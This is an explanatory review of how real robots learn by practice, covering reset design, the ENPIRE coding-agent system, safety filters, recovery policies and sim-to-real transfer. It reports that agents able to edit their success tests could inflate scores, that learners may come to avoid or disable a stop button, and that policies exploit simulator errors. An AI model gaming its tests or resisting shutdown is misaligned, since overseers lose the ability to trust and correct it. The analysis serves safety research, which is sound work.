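Some tasks can't be reset. A robot can't uncut a carrot, separate two welded plates or remove marker ink from paper. A person or another robot has to bring new material for every attempt, which may be harder than the task itself. Practice also uses up a lot of material. A robot that needed 1,000 attempts to learn to slice carrots would need up to 1,000 carrots.

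Wear affects legged robots as well as grippers. A learned walking policy can stop working after a few weeks because the motors and joints no longer behave as they did in training. The policy can adapt if it keeps learning, but that makes it harder to tell whether a change in the training helped. To compare two policies fairly, researchers need to alternate them on the same robots over the same period, so that wear affects both equally.

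Cameras can also move out of position. If a camera one metre above a table tilts by one degree, the centre of its view shifts by 17 millimetres, enough to spoil many grasps in a system that relies on exact calibration. Networks trained with several camera positions, like those of Levine and colleagues, should tolerate small shifts better.

Running at night can make a policy more robust by exposing it to different light. But when Ibarz and colleagues checked some of their recordings, they found that the ceiling lights had been switching off automatically for part of the night, which left the pictures almost black and compromised the data. They recommend regularly checking samples of the data and starting to train on it early, since a fault does much less harm if it is found on the second day than after two months. They also advise finding the cause of every stoppage and adding a backup for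 it.

### ENPIRE: coding agents that write the resets

All these methods require someone to design the reset, the success test and the limits on movement. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) gave much of this work to coding agents, which are programs that use language models to write and run software. The team came from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley.

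In the first stage, the agents write three things for each task: the limits on the robot's movement, a test for success and a reset routine. People judge the results and the agents revise them. The team then locks all three. In the second stage, the agents try to raise the success rate on real robots by rewriting the training code. If they could still change the test, they could raise the measured success rate by loosening it.

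Reset routines can involve many steps. To practise fitting a graphics card into a computer, the robot finds the motherboard and the slot, grips the card, uses the motor forces to check that its grip is holding, pulls the card out and carries it to a waiting position. The robots also limit their grip force, so when a part jams, the arm stalls instead of breaking something.

One success test checks whether a zip tie is fastened by finding the strap and the head in the camera images and testing whether the strap passes through the head. From a single angle, a strap behind the head can look as if it goes through, so the test uses two cameras, one above and one to the right. To check the test, people recorded a few minutes of separate labelled examples. The agent could study the examples that its test got wrong, but it couldn't train on them or change how the score was calculated.

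This safeguard is sensible but incomplete, because an agent that studies its errors on a small collection of pictures can tailor the test to those pictures. Xiao and colleagues report that the test takes less than 150 milliseconds but give no error rate, although the whole second stage relies on tests like this one.

For the second stage, the team built eight identical stations, each with two arms, its own computer and its own agent. The agents shared code and results through Git, a version-control system. They could run commands without human approval and had unrestricted internet access, although each was supposed to stay within a single code repository. The agents tried imitation learning, several kinds of reinforcement learning and combinations of the two to insert pins into 4-millimetre holes. Of the changes the team highlights, the most useful was a penalty for straying from demonstrated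 movements, which raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later changes added about one point each.

### How good the robots became

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99% on tasks that include inserting pins, cutting a zip tie and Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a matching outline. But an attempt counted as a success if the robot managed the task within eight retries. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ on each of eight independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is

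$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

which is already 99% when $p$ is 45%. ENPIRE's retries aren't independent, because the policy sees what went wrong and can correct for it, while a badly jammed part might also make the next try harder. So 45% isn't an estimate of how often the robot succeeds first time. It only shows that 99% with retries is compatible with a much lower first-time rate, which the paper doesn't give. The team argues that recovering from mistakes matters for real use, which is true for a pin that the robot can simply try again. It is less true when the first mistake ruins the part.

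For the pins, the agents had to reach 50 successes in a row. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time has an 8% chance of doing that in a given set of 50 attempts, but about a 90% chance of doing it somewhere in 500. The task is also narrower than it sounds, because the reset script picks up a pin and holds it above the hole before every attempt, so the policy has to learn only the insertion. This is an efficient way to practise the hardest step, but the robot also needs the script when it does the job for real.

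Push-T was the clearest example of success in simulation failing to carry over to a real robot. All three agents the team tested solved the task in simulation by writing control programs. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did so within about two hours, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code took twice that. On the real robot, two of the three failed. In the simulator, the block moves the same way every time, so an agent can tell whether a change to its program helped. On a real table, friction and the robot's own movements vary between attempts, so a good change can look bad after a few unlucky tries.

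People still described the tasks, recorded examples of success and failure, decided how accurate and fast the tests had to be, and judged the agents' first-stage work. They also built the stations, and the acknowledgements list five people for operating the fleet. The training times cover only the second stage, and the paper doesn't report how many hours people spent on the first. It also doesn't report who supplied new zip ties after each cut.

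### More robots, less work from each

Adding robots made the second stage faster, but not in proportion.

| | One robot | Eight robots | Total robot time, one robot | Total robot time, eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 5 hours | 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | over 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | over 1.5 hours | about 5 hours |

With eight times as many robots, the team got its result only about two and a half times sooner. As the fleet grew, each robot spent a smaller share of its time running experiments, because the agents spent longer reading and summarising each other's work. Even a single robot stood idle while its agent read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model.

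The cost of the language model rose faster still. Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, but rose sharply at eight. The total number of tokens needed to produce a successful policy also grew much faster than the training time shrank. For a single task like Push-T, one robot working for an afternoon would be cheaper, and a fleet makes sense mainly when the result is urgent.

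## Limiting harm while the robot explores

A robot that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is dangerous by trying it, unless something stops it first. This matters little with a wooden block on a table, but a great deal with a glass vase, an expensive gripper or a person's hand. Practice is also riskier than doing the task after training, because exploration adds randomness to the robot's movements.

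### Fences, speed limits and soft arms

The simplest protection is a fence with a gate that cuts power to the motors when it opens. It keeps people out of reach whatever the policy does, but it doesn't protect the robot or anything else inside.

Speed limits make collisions milder. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so slowing it from 1 metre a second to 0.25 reduces the energy by a factor of 16. A force limit stops the arm when a sensor measures too much force, though the force keeps building until the arm reacts.

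Compliant control makes the arm behave like a spring. The motors pull the gripper towards its target with a force

$$F = k\,(x_{\text{target}} - x)$$

where $k$ is the stiffness. Suppose the policy mistakenly sends the gripper to a point 5 centimetres below the table top. A stiff arm, with $k$ at 5,000 newtons per metre, presses on the table with 250 newtons, about the weight of a 25-kilogram load. With $k$ at 300, it presses with 15 newtons. The soft arm is less accurate, however. If friction resists with 6 newtons, it stops 2 centimetres short of its target, while the stiff arm stops about a millimetre short.

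The robot doesn't have to learn these limits, and they hold as long as the learning program can't change them. ENPIRE, for example, locked the limits on movement before its agents started rewriting the training code. But fixed limits are crude, because a speed limit low enough to make an arm safe beside a vase also slows it in empty air.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action against the current situation and changes or blocks it before it reaches the motors. One common design uses a control barrier function, and *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory. The designer chooses a quantity $h$ that stays positive as long as the robot is safe, and the filter enforces

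$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a constant. For an arm moving straight towards a wall at speed $v$, $h$ can be the distance to the wall. The distance then shrinks at rate $v$, so the rule becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha$ at 2 per second and the wall 0.1 metres away, the arm may move at up to 0.2 metres a second. If the policy asks for 0.5, the filter sends 0.2 to the motors. If it asks for 0.15, the filter leaves the command alone. The limit falls as the wall gets closer, so an arm that always moves at the limit covers 86% of the remaining distance every second and never quite arrives.

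This guarantee depends on an accurate distance measurement. The table gives the speed in metres per second that the filter allows with an accurate sensor, with a sensor that reads 5 centimetres too far, and with an accurate sensor whose reading the filter reduces by 5 centimetres as a safety margin.

| True distance | Accurate sensor | Reads 5 cm too far | Accurate, with a 5 cm margin |
|---|---|---|---|
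| 20 cm | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 cm | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 cm | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 cm | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the faulty sensor, the arm can hit the wall at 0.1 metres a second. The margin prevents this, but the arm can no longer pick up anything within 5 centimetres of the wall. Choosing a margin also requires knowing how large the error can get. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) assumes a known bound. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a suitably cautious filter keeps its full guarantee under small errors, but under larger ones it can only keep the robot within a somewhat bigger region than the designer intended. Too much caution makes the commands jump about when the readings change slightly. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues used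 a physical Segway to test a filter that allows for measurement errors. The Segway estimated its position with an onboard stereo camera.

A wrong model of the robot's motion is just as dangerous. At a distance of one metre, the wall rule allows a speed of 2 metres per second. If the arm can slow by only 1 metre per second each second, it needs two metres to stop, so it hits the wall. A better filter accounts for braking. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to motion models that are somewhat wrong. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) adds that delays and outside disturbances can also weaken the protection on hardware.

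None of these corrections helps with a hazard omitted from $h$. If $h$ measures only the distance to the wall, the filter won't stop the arm from sweeping a glass off the table, even with a perfect sensor and motion model.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, used a filter to protect a real four-legged robot while it learned. The filter lets a learner policy practise the task until the robot comes close to falling, then switches to a recovery policy. Before switching back, the filter uses a simplified model of the robot's body to predict the next few steps under the learner policy. If it predicts that the robot will come close to falling again, the recovery policy stays in control. Without this check, control could switch back and forth so often that the learner policy hardly got to practise.

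The robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of practice. In one task, it learned to walk with less energy and became 34% more efficient. In another, it learned to place its feet 40.9% closer together, which makes falling easier. In simulation, the robot fell 48.6% less often on average than with earlier methods and earned similar or better rewards. So the protection didn't noticeably hold back learning, but the team needed a usable model of the robot's body and a recovery policy to start with.

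### Giving the robot a budget for harm

It is hard to write down an $h$ for spilling water or crushing a strawberry. A team can instead give harmful events a cost, much as it gives successes a reward, and ask for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the budget. This is constrained reinforcement learning. Keeping costs separate from rewards means that a robot can't make up for breaking something by working faster.

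However, the budget limits only the average damage. Suppose it is $1 per attempt. One policy scuffs the table every time, causing $1 of damage. Another destroys a $10,000 gripper once in 10,000 attempts, on average, and otherwise does no damage. Both meet the budget exactly, but the second looks safer in a short test because it has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 attempts without an accident.

One alternative is to limit the probability of any harmful event. But a 1% limit per attempt still allows an average of five accidents in 500 attempts, and it treats a scratch and a broken gripper alike. The limit also doesn't necessarily apply during practice, so a method could exceed it thousands of times before finding a policy that meets it.

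### Learned recovery policies

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, tried to keep the robot safe during practice. They trained a safety critic, a Q-function that predicts harm instead of reward:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\, c_{t+k}\right]$$

Here $c$ is 1 in a harmful situation, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. If the value for a proposed action is above a threshold, the computer discards the action and lets a recovery policy act instead. The recovery policy's only goal is to lower the predicted risk. *Leave no Trace* cancelled actions in a similar way, but then tried to return everything to the starting state, whereas here the robot only has to get somewhere safe nearby.

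The team tested this on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, rather imprecise arms. The robot had to use images from an overhead camera to bring the tip of an instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. On this task, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps therefore scores $0.55^5$, or just over 0.05, so even a perfect critic would trigger an intervention only about five steps before a collision.

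The critic needs examples of collisions before practice starts. To collect them, the team deliberately drove the instrument towards the nearest obstacle and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of them in collision. This is fine with plastic obstacles, but it would be expensive with glass vases, and nobody can do it with people.

Over three runs, the ratio of successes to collisions was about three times that of the next best method, which subtracts an adjustable penalty for risk from the reward. The robot also learned faster. Without any protection, it never made progress from the harder of two starting positions. Because a collision ends the attempt, a robot that crashes less gets more practice at the later parts of a task.

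In most of the simulated tasks, when something still went wrong, the recovery policy was usually already in control. Thananjeyan and colleagues found this encouraging, because the robot could call a person at that point. But on the physical obstacle task, every collision happened while the ordinary policy was in control. The critic had failed to detect the danger, so the robot wouldn't have called anyone.

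*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method for robots that already have some skill. Its system, FARL, uses a learned dynamics model to predict a few steps ahead. A person steers the robot through examples of the task, failures and recoveries, which takes 30 to 60 minutes per task. The failure predictor and the recovery policy then stay fixed while the robot practises.

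In tests of FARL, a Franka arm practiced three tasks, making 50 attempts at each. In one, the arm pushed an object around a wall without touching it. In another, it pushed an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving. In the third, it kicked a ball across uneven turf without letting it roll out of bounds. Failures that would need a person's help fell by 73.1% on average, compared with the same learning method without protection. Each step in a failed state counts as a failure, so one bad attempt may count more than once.

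The paper also reports an 11.3% improvement in performance, which matches FARL's average gain from before practice to after it. By the same calculation, the unprotected robot gained 15%, though it started lower. FARL finished ahead on two of the three tasks and slightly behind on the third, and results varied widely between attempts. It made practice much safer, but there is little sign that it made learning faster.

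In FARL's simulated tests, three standard constrained methods started from the same pretrained policy as FARL but ended with far lower returns on all four tasks. On one task, the best of the three scored 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. Li and colleagues suspect that these methods pull the policy away from what it has already learned. FARL itself still had between 879 and 3,393 failed attempts per task over a million steps.

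A learned critic can also adjust an action instead of handing over control. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes one filter that switches to a fallback policy when the critic predicts a violation, and another that looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. Its own method trains a small correction to a finished policy, to stop a robot hand from dropping the object it is turning. All such filters are estimates, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls its learned filters approximations of a perfect one. That paper could prove another filter valid in its simulated tests because the robot was a car, which was safe once it stopped, unlike a two-legged robot in mid-stride.

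### Guarantees during practice

Some recent methods come with a proof that covers practice as well as the finished policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy that already stays within budget, perhaps one from a simulator. The robot tries new actions but switches back to the cautious policy before it could exceed the budget. Suppose the budget for an attempt is 10 and the robot has already used 6. The computer predicts that a new action, followed by the cautious policy, would use another 2, and it adds 3 because the dynamics model's predictions are uncertain in this situation. The total is 11, so the robot switches to the cautious policy. After more practice, the predictions are less uncertain and the computer adds only 1. The total is then 9, so the robot may try the action.

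With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the true dynamics lie within the model's stated uncertainty, and that the designer knows certain limits on how abruptly the dynamics can change. In the experiments, the models are neural networks, which can make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. The budget limits only the average cost, so a rare but severe accident can still fall within it.

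In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) handle uncertainty by keeping several plausible dynamics models and requiring a policy to satisfy the constraints in all of them. If four models predict that the gripper will clear a vase and one predicts a collision, the robot has to do something else. This can still fail if all the models share a mistake, which is likely when they learned from the same data. Both teams tested their methods in simulation and on real hardware. These tests are good evidence that the methods are practical, but they can't show that the assumptions hold on another robot.

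### When limits get in the way

Limits can exclude movements that a task needs. The limits that protected QT-Opt's arms from collisions also kept them from reaching small objects in the corners of the bin. If a part needs 50 newtons to snap into place and the force limit is 20, the robot will never succeed, and its records will look like those of a robot that hasn't learned yet.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains VLAs partly inside a learned model of the world, reports the same conflict. In tests on a Franka arm, some competing methods collided with obstacles, and others became too cautious once a safety filter was added. SafeDojo's own policy completed 76% of attempts at five tasks, and 70% safely, averaged over a modest number of trials.

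But limits can help learning too. Smith and colleagues' simulated A1 made no progress until they restricted its joints to a narrow range. A good limit removes movements that are both dangerous and useless. A sensible way to find one is to have a person steer the robot through the task with all the limits on, because if the person can't do it, the robot probably can't either.

The learner also needs a record of when its actions are overridden. Suppose it proposes a fast swing and the recovery policy lifts the arm instead. If the computer stores only the lift, the learner can't learn that proposing the swing was pointless. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action together with what actually happened. Without this, their simulated robot rarely completed its task. Yang and colleagues also subtract 1 from the reward for every step the recovery policy controls. *Turning Safety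 into Competence* (2026) trains each policy with the same filter it will later run with, so it learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

All of this teaches the robot to avoid being overridden. That is desirable when the override comes from a filter that keeps the robot from hitting a wall, but it can be a problem when a person presses a stop button.

### Learning from being stopped

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is then 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry. A robot that could disable its off switch would also have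 a reason to do so.

Under one definition, a learner is safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as a learner that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. A robot could learn to seek them if the person who stops it also puts the block back in an easy position, since being stopped can then lead to more reward.

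Their solution is to treat an interruption as an action forced on the robot, not as something that the world does to it. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, the method behind QT-Opt, bases its target on the best next action. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next, even if someone forced it:

$$y_{\text{Sarsa}} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

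Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Under Q-learning, going outside is worth 0.9, because the best next action is to carry a box. Under Sarsa, it is worth only 0.45, because the next action is a forced shutdown half the time. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

Sarsa needs only a small change. A version called Safe Sarsa replaces the forced action in the target with one the robot's own policy would have chosen. The actor-critic methods used to teach robots to walk have a similar target, since it is calculated from the action the actor would take next.

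Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa converge to the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The proof needs a finite number of situations and actions, a way to get from any situation to any other, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates, and endless exploration of every action in every situation. This last condition has an awkward consequence. If the stop button always works in some situation, the robot never finds out what would have happened next. The proof therefore lets the robot ignore some presses. In one version, a press works with probability

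$$\theta = 1 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ counts visits to the situation and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c$ at 1, the robot ignores one press in ten on its hundredth visit and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. They also prove a weaker result for an idealised learner that no computer could run.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that an algorithm's response to altered actions doesn't depend only on whether it is on-policy, like Sarsa, or off-policy, like Q-learning. One way of extending Sarsa to altered actions ends up behaving like Q-learning, and another doesn't. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), one Sarsa variant tries to disable its off switch. Methods that score whole attempts have a different problem. If someone had stopped one of Kohl and Stone's robot dogs halfway and the computer had still counted the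 time, the gait would have looked slow.

### A real arm with an emergency stop

An emergency stop on a robot arm should cut power through a separate circuit that the policy can't reach, so the arm can't learn to disable it. The stop should work every time, whatever the proof requires. If people always stop the arm at a certain point, it won't learn what lies beyond, but that is a reasonable limitation to accept for safety.

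The arm can still learn to avoid situations in which people tend to stop it. Suppose the bin on its left is quicker to use but stands beside a walkway, and staff stop the arm whenever someone passes. The arm may come to prefer the bin on the right. Q-learning doesn't prevent this if the computer wrongly records the stop as the policy's command with a reward of 0, because the algorithm then learns a low value for the command itself. Storing the proposed action was the right choice for Recovery RL's filter, but here it would bring back the bias that Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove, so a robot with both a filter and a stop button should record the two kinds of intervention differently.

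Deleting the interrupted attempts isn't safe either. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts to lift a glass would succeed and 80 would break it, and a person stops 70 of those 80 in time. If the stopped attempts are deleted, the records show 20 successes in 30 attempts, or 67%, when the true success rate is 20%.

It also matters why the person pressed the button. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so the robot has nothing to learn from an interruption. But if the arm was about to crush someone's hand, the reward had probably left something out, and a robot that doesn't learn from the stop will keep rating that movement highly. HIL-SERL instead learns from a person's corrections. Operators can handle both cases by logging a reason for every stop. A stop for a passing colleague should carry no penalty, while a near miss should count as a harmful event for the safety critic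 to learn from.

The paper contains no robot experiments, and its proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover neural networks that work from camera images. For a real robot arm, it is more useful as a guide to keeping records than as a guarantee. It also leaves open how a robot should handle planned stops. For example, a robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. every day should put down a glass it is carrying before then, but it shouldn't resist the shutdown.

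## Practising in simulation first

A simulated robot can fall a million times without being damaged or needing someone to pick it up. But a simulated fall is informative only if a real robot would have fallen too. Practice on a real robot avoids this problem, but each failure takes time and can damage something. Teams therefore have to decide how much of the practice to do in simulation. They usually do nearly all of it there for walking, but simulation is much less reliable for handling objects.

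Simulating walking mainly requires a model of the robot's own body, and engineers have its measurements because they designed it. The surroundings can be little more than bumpy ground. A walking policy also issues new commands many times a second, so it can correct for moderate errors in the model. Handling objects requires a model of every object as well. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone has to build each scene by hand, and that soft materials and the varied look of real surfaces are hard to simulate. Handling also requires more precision. A foot that lands a centimetre off target usually still supports the robot, while a peg a centimetre off misses its hole. All three of ENPIRE's coding agents solved Push-T in simulation, but only one also solved it on a real table.

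### The standard recipe for legged robots

A single graphics card can simulate thousands of robots at once. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes 4,096 four-legged robots practising together on one card. Even at real-time speed, an hour of simulation would give them 171 days of practice in total. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports training walking policies for two human-shaped robots in that time, also on one card. Its off-policy methods, including a version of soft actor-critic, were considerably faster than the on-policy methods most teams use in simulation. Speed matters because the first policy rarely works well on the real robot, so the team has to see what goes wrong, correct the simulator and train again.

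Each simulated robot gets slightly different physics, a technique called domain randomisation. Seo and colleagues varied mass, friction and the delay before a command takes effect, and shoved the robots every 5 to 10 seconds. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) adds gravity, foot size and motor strength to the list. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t \;\middle|\; \xi\right]\right]$$

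where $\xi$ stands for the settings of one simulated robot. The hope is that the real robot will behave like one of the thousands in the simulation.

Averaging can make a policy too cautious. Suppose striding earns a reward of 10 on dry ground and 0 on ice, where the robot falls, while shuffling earns 6 on both. If a tenth of the simulated robots practise on ice, striding averages 9 and the policy learns to stride. If half of them do, striding averages 5 and the policy learns to shuffle, even on dry ground. With that same even split, a robot that could tell the surfaces apart would average 8 by striding on dry ground and shuffling on ice.

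The simulator has the exact friction on file, but a real robot has no sensor for it. Many teams get around this with a teacher and a student. In the version by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, the teacher receives information that only a simulator can supply, such as the forces on the feet and the weight of any load. One network compresses this into a short list of numbers, $z_{\text{teacher}}$. The student receives only recent readings from sensors that the real robot has, such as joint angles and the body's rotation. A second network learns to produce the same numbers from these readings by minimising

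$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_{\text{student}} - z_{\text{teacher}} \rVert^2\right]$$

and teacher and student share the network that turns the numbers into movements. This can work because friction and load leave traces in the readings. A leg moves differently when its foot slips, for example. Only the student runs on the real robot.

The resulting policies transfer to real robots. A Unitree G1 running one of Seo and colleagues' policies completed a dance of more than two minutes, although this doesn't show how often the robot would fall.

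In a famous early success with random variation, OpenAI trained a humanlike robot hand in simulation to turn a block in 2018. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) extended the approach to turning the faces of a cube. Each project needed a model of only one object to handle, which a team can build in advance, but nobody can do that for everything in a kitchen.

### Where simulators go wrong

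Contact is the hardest part to simulate. Simulators move time forward in small steps and typically check for contact at each one. If a step lasts 5 milliseconds and a gripper moves at 1 metre a second, the gripper travels 5 millimetres between checks. When two shapes overlap, the simulator pushes them apart with a force that only approximates what real surfaces do. These errors can be acceptable when simulating a foot on the ground, but may be too large when a part has to fit into a narrow slot.

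Real sensor readings are also noisy and late. If a robot walks at 1 metre a second and its map of the ground is 60 milliseconds old, the robot is 6 centimetres further on than the map suggests. *Remember Where You Walk* includes delays of up to 60 milliseconds in training. Real motors also don't deliver exactly the movement that the policy commands. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* reports that the real robot had significant problems until the team added a network that models the motors' response.

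Random variation helps only with the settings a team varies, and only within the ranges it chooses. Dai and colleagues tested these limits on a 19-kilogram robot with two legs and pointed feet. In one test it carried 15 kilograms, and in another it walked on a slippery floor. The narrow training range included loads of up to 3 kilograms and friction coefficients down to 0.4. The wide range included loads of up to 20 kilograms and friction coefficients down to 0.05, so it covered both tests. The table gives the share of ten-second walking commands that each policy completed in a second simulator.

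| Training method | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow variation | 3% | 54% |
| Wide variation | 0% | 0% |
| Wide variation, with conditions inferred from recent movements | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator settings fitted to recorded data | 96% | 0% |
| Practice inside a learned dynamics model | 97% | 99% |

With wide variation alone, the robot sank into a deep crouch and walked on its knees. This kept it stable, but the team counted it as a failure because the task was to walk upright. The fitted simulator failed on the slippery floor because its estimated friction coefficient was 0.89, while the true value was 0.25. With the robot's whole weight on one foot, that foot could take a sideways push of 166 newtons before slipping at the estimated friction, but only 47 newtons at the true friction.

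For the last method, 20 versions of the policy walked under the new conditions for about 30 minutes. The team used the recordings to correct a dynamics model first trained on data from the simulator, then had the policy practise in the corrected model. On the real robot, the policy trained with narrow variation failed every trial. After the extra practice, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oiled plastic sheet. This is a clear improvement, but even five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The team compared only these two policies on hardware, so the evidence that this method outperforms the others comes only from simulation.

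### Exploiting the simulator's mistakes

Training reinforces whatever scores well in the simulator, including movements that work only because of an error in it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this from researchers who use simulated evolution, which makes random changes to many designs and keeps the ones with the best scores. This method differs from reinforcement learning, but both search for high scores, so they find the same kind of loophole.

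In one case, Karl Sims wanted to evolve creatures that could swim. Some of them twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at impossible speeds. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each time step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step:

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2)\,E_n$$

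Here $\omega$ is the rate of swinging in radians per second and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings at a rate of 1 gains about 1% in energy over a second. At a rate of 10, its energy grows to 2.7 times its starting value in the same time, so fast twitching produced energy from nothing.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During a long time step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and the force that pushed the cells out made the robots vibrate across the floor. The team had to raise the robots' minimum size, add damping and change how the simulator chose its time steps.

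Errors in a learned dynamics model are harder to spot than a robot's vibration on video, and they tend to occur where the model has little data. Dai and colleagues' model therefore makes several predictions of each next state, and the policy loses reward when they differ. In simulated tests on slippery ground, the policy succeeded 94% of the time with a moderate penalty and 78% with none. A penalty ten times as strong lowered success to 60%, because it kept the policy from changing enough.

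### Simulators learned from video

A video world model predicts what the video would show next if the robot made a given movement. The policy chooses a movement based on the current image, the model generates the next frames, and the policy uses those to choose again. A separate network judges whether the finished video shows a success. Nobody has to model the objects by hand, so a photograph and an instruction are enough to set up a practice scene.

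World-Gymnast's video model learned from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings. Sharma and colleagues trained policies in this model and in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator, then compared them on real robot arms, with 50 trials per task.

| Task | Before practice | After practice in SIMPLER | After practice in predicted video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
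| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put a toy eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put a toy eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Practising in predicted video worked better than practising in SIMPLER on three of the four tasks, even though SIMPLER included copies of the test scenes and the video training didn't include these tasks. The rewards also differed, because the SIMPLER policy needed credit for partial progress, so the comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect. In another test, the policy practised in predicted video that started from a picture of the drawer it would have to close. Its success rate on that task rose to 100%, but it generally got worse at the others.

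In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) also started with Open X-Embodiment, then trained their video model further on 128 real attempts by the policy. The policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to fit a square piece over a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance. Practice in predicted video raised its success rate from 53% to 70% over 30 real trials, while training directly on the same 128 attempts raised it to 60%. Practice in video therefore gave five more successes than the original policy and three more than direct training, differences small enough that they could be luck. In a conventional simulator, where the team ran far more tests, the average success rate over four tasks rose from 34% to 47% with 128 attempts and to 58% with 1,280. The policy also learned to lift the piece and realign it after a collision, whereas the original policy kept pushing until time ran out.

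In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a video model trained on DROID, another large collection of robot recordings. They tested five kinds of task, including scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard. For each kind, they supplied 25 demonstrations, then ran two rounds of 50 real attempts. After each round, they updated the video model and generated 500 imagined attempts per task. The policy then learned from the successful attempts, both real and imagined. Its success rate on the real robot rose by 39.2 percentage points. Learning from the real successes alone produced a gain 11.6 points smaller, so the real attempts account for most of the improvement.

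The real attempts also made the video model more accurate. Demonstrations nearly always end in success, so they provide few examples of a spoon slipping or a block sliding off a stack. Guo and colleagues replayed the robot's movements from 50 real clips, 30 of them successes and 20 failures. A model trained further only on demonstrations correctly predicted 28 of the successes but wrongly predicted success for 11 of the failures. After training on the robot's own attempts as well, it made that mistake only once, though it correctly predicted only 26 of the successes.

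This matters a great deal for a policy that learns from imagined successes. If 30% of the movements it tries would work in reality, then at the first model's error rates only 42% of the predicted successes would be real, compared with 88% for the second. Dai and colleagues had the same problem with walking when a dynamics model that had learned from a single well-trained policy predicted steady walking for another policy that fell over immediately.

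### RESET: rebuilding a scene from one demonstration

*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the ReLMM team) uses coding agents to build a conventional simulation of a real task. A person steers the robot through the task once while a camera records colour and depth. One agent models the objects from the first frame. The success test, such as whether the apple is lying still in the bowl, is based on the final scene, and a person confirms the test.

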